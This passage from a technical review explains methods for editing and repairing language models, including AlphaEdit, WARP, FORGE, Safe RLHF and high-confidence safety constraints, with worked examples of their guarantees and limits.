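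| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The test compares two answers, so a score near 50% is no better than guessing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up as edits accumulate, but they could not explain why GPT-J recovered. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an error in the evaluation.

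Other abilities also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. None of the edits concerned refusals, so edits unrelated to safety can still affect it.

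AlphaEdit also failed on some newer models after only 2,000 edits. It scored 99.8% on the original wording with Qwen2.5-3B, but 48.9% with Phi-3 and 45.3% with Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that it probably failed on Gemma 2 because that model rescales the edited layer's output, so a change to W no longer adds the intended amount to the result.

High scores on these tests do not guarantee usable text. The edited models wrote incoherent passages even where the probabilities of the new answers were as high as in the original study. A fault in the code that generates text caused part of the problem, but the incoherence remained after Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code. They could not tell whether the remaining incoherence came from the software or from the edits.

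The tests cover rephrased questions but not implied facts. If an edit changes the host city of the Olympic Games from Paris to Rome, the model should also give Italy as the host country. But a question about the country involves a different relation, and so a different k, which is not part of the edit's target or constraints. A high score on rephrased questions is therefore little evidence that the model's knowledge is still consistent.

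### Repair from rules

Rules could cover implied facts. *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (Mousavi and Termehchy, 2023) proposes borrowing the kind of rules used in databases, where users state general conditions such as "every employee is a person" and software corrects the entries that violate them. The paper describes two ways to repair a language model.

The first approach finds and edits each fact that violates a rule. There are usually many ways to do this. If a model gives two birthplaces for each of 20 people, and the repair keeps one for each person, there are 2²⁰ possible repairs, or about a million. Database researchers often prefer the repairs that differ least from the original data, and Mousavi and Termehchy suggest doing the same for models. But a rule that applies to 10,000 facts could require more edits than AlphaEdit reliably handled.

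The second method would edit the rule itself. Mousavi and Termehchy hypothesise that a model may store a general rule, perhaps incompletely, in fewer weights than all the facts that follow from it. If so, correcting those weights would be faster than correcting every fact, but the method depends on finding those weights.

### Proofs for individual outputs

Exact repair is possible for language models if the specification is a finite list of inputs. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) applies it to BERT and DistilBERT, two models that assign labels to text, to correct errors that attackers had caused by slightly altering sentences. With two labels, the output layer has few weights to adjust, so WARP changes the larger layer before it. That layer's effect on the scores is not linear, so WARP approximates it with a linear function and solves a quadratic program for the smallest change.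 It repeats both steps from the new weights until the actual network gives every listed sentence the right label with a set margin.

| Task and model | Sentences repaired | Accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy on other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 108 of 108 | 98.2% → 91.4% | 22.3% → 69.0% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 105 of 105 | 98.5% → 92.7% | 23.2% → 64.7% |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 47 of 47 | 99.2% → 83.8% | 37.4% → 44.1% |
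| Entailment, BERT | 50 of 50 | 99.0% → 86.2% | 39.3% → 47.9% |

The entailment task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. The ordinary text consisted of examples that the model classified correctly after brief preparatory training, just before the quadratic program ran. The test could therefore detect losses of accuracy but not gains, so the net loss may be smaller than it appears. Without the constraints that preserved the labels of 200 or 800 other sentences, accuracy on ordinary text fell to almost zero.

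WARP also proves that each repaired label stays the same under small changes to the vector that enters the repaired layer. The proof covers only a region around that vector, and replacing one word in the input can move the vector out of the region.

In October 2026, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, extended the approach to models that write text. Their aim was to remove toxic language about groups of people, and a separate classifier scored how toxic each text was. FORGE works as follows:

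1. Generate a response and find the first point at which its toxicity score exceeds 0.1.
2. Delete each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to the score.
3. Try the 30 highest-scoring tokens in that position, and sort them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. Find the smallest change to the output layer that puts the best acceptable token ahead of the main toxic ones by a margin of 0.1, while protected tokens elsewhere keep their lead.
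5. Generate the response again, and undo the change if toxicity rises by more than 0.02.

The fourth step is exact because the output layer computes the scores as Wh, where h is the vector that reaches it. Suppose that a toxic token scores 0.4 higher than an acceptable one. For the acceptable token to lead by the required margin of 0.1, the gap between their scores must change by 0.5. If these are the only two tokens that matter, the smallest edit adds a multiple of h to the acceptable token's row of W and subtracts the same multiple from the toxic token's row, which raises the first score by 0.25 and lowers the second by 0.25.

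Hsu and colleagues repaired five models with up to 3 billion parameters, using at most 42 prompts, and tested the repaired models on 1,886 other prompts. They also tried a version of FORGE that replaces the fourth step with an AlphaEdit-style edit to earlier layers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The ranges cover the five models.

| Method | Reduction in average toxicity | Increase in perplexity |
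|---|---|---|
| FORGE, quadratic program | 70.9–90.1% | 6.3–20.4% |
| FORGE, null-space edit | 70.5–93.7% | 0.1–20.0% |
| Fine-tuning, small update to output layer | 18.8–67.8% | 20.6–187.6% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 63.7–96.9% | 407–29,620% |

The improvement on new prompts was measured, not proved. FORGE proves only that an acceptable token outscores certain toxic ones at each repaired position, given exactly the text that precedes it. A different prompt produces a different h, to which the proof does not apply. The check in the fifth step is also a weak guarantee. FORGE allows up to 15 changes per response, and each may raise toxicity by 0.02, so the check alone would permit a total rise of 0.3.

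### Limiting average harm

For a requirement as broad as harmlessness, engineers usually tune the whole model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Tuning then raises the predicted reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The constrained version adds a second learned model that scores harm:

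maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π₀)
subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt and y a response, r scores helpfulness and c scores harm. π₀ is the original model, π is the tuned one, and E denotes an average over prompts and responses. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀. Without the reward term, this is the KL projection from the previous section, and the general solution has the same form:

π(y given x) ∝ π₀(y given x) exp((r − λc) / β)

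The multiplier λ is the amount of reward deducted per unit of harm. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question half the time and otherwise refuses. An answer has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, a refusal scores zero on both, and β is 1. Tuning for reward alone would increase the share of harmful answers from 50% to 73%. Limiting that share to 10% requires λ ≈ 3.20.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) first required every response to have a harm score of zero or below. They replaced this with a limit on the average score because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter version. The average is a much weaker constraint. If 90% of responses score −2 and 10% score +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

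The training method is primal-dual, meaning it alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting the multiplier, λ. It raises λ when average harm is above the limit and lowers λ when average harm is below it. In the example, λ = 1 would leave harmful answers at 50%, so training would raise λ. At λ = 4, harmful answers would fall to 4.7%, so training would lower λ.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had used to provoke harmful responses. On a separate set of prompts, the share of responses that human reviewers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and reviewers also rated the final model as more helpful. Training with a fixed harm weight gave worse combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness at all seven values tested, from 0.01 to 100. The harm scores contain errors, since the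 models that produced them classified only 84.5% to 95.6% of test responses correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Primal-dual training can be unstable, and each new value of λ requires more training of the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, compute λ first and then train once. They use the dual function, which for the problem above is:

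D(λ) = β Eₓ[ln E₀ exp((r + λ(d − c)) / β)]

Eₓ is an average over prompts, and E₀ is an average over the original model's responses to each prompt. D has one variable for each constraint, however many parameters the language model has. It is convex, so a simple search finds its lowest point among non-negative values of λ. The slope of D is the limit d minus the tuned model's predicted average harm. If the constraint affects the solution, the slope is zero at the lowest point, so predicted harm equals the limit there.

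Engineers can do all of this without tuning a model. They sample responses from the original model, score them once, and weight each by exp((r − λc) / β) to predict the effect of tuning with any λ. In the example, an answer has weight e^(1−λ) and a refusal has weight 1, so an answer has 10% of the total weight when λ ≈ 3.20.

Huang and colleagues tested this in 2024, again on Alpaca-7B, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They set eight safety targets, computed λ for each and tuned a model with it. On test prompts, the measured safety scores were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met their targets. Larger values of λ made the models safer but less helpful. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the computed λ tended to be too high, especially for strict targets.

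The formula describes the best possible distribution of responses, but a real network only approximates it. Weighting also cannot add safe responses that are missing from the sample. If the original model almost never refuses a certain request, even a sample of 128 responses may contain no refusal.

### Testing the average on new prompts

A model may meet its limit on the training prompts and exceed it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test on prompts kept out of training. From m responses with average harm c̄ and standard deviation s, they compute an upper bound on the true average:

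c̄ + t s / √m

The number t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. The method releases the model only if this bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. Suppose the limit is zero, the measured average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 responses the bound is −0.3, so the model passes. With 100 responses the bound is +0.8, so the model fails even though its measured average is below the limit. To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter constraint that includes a similar allowance for uncertainty.

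In 30 trials on a small model, with the method set to 90% confidence, no released model exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), just under the 10% the method allows. Every model passed the final test, so the trials did not show the test rejecting a model that exceeds the limit.

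Chittepu and colleagues also compared the new method with Safe RLHF at five limits on average harm, from 0 down to −12. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new one met −9 and −12. They ran each comparison once, so the results show that Safe RLHF can miss a limit but not how often it does.

Later methods address other weaknesses of the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one of them, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model generates text, so it is closer to a shield than to a repair.

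A bound on average harm is a different kind of guarantee from a verifier's proof. When PREPARED repaired an image classifier, the proof covered every image in certain small regions, however rare. The bound from Chittepu and colleagues' test allows individual harmful responses, holds with a chosen probability, and assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If 2% of prompts concern dangerous topics and the model responds harmfully to half of them, 1% of all responses are harmful. If the share of these prompts later rises to 20%, the rate of harmful responses rises to 10%, even if the model is unchanged.
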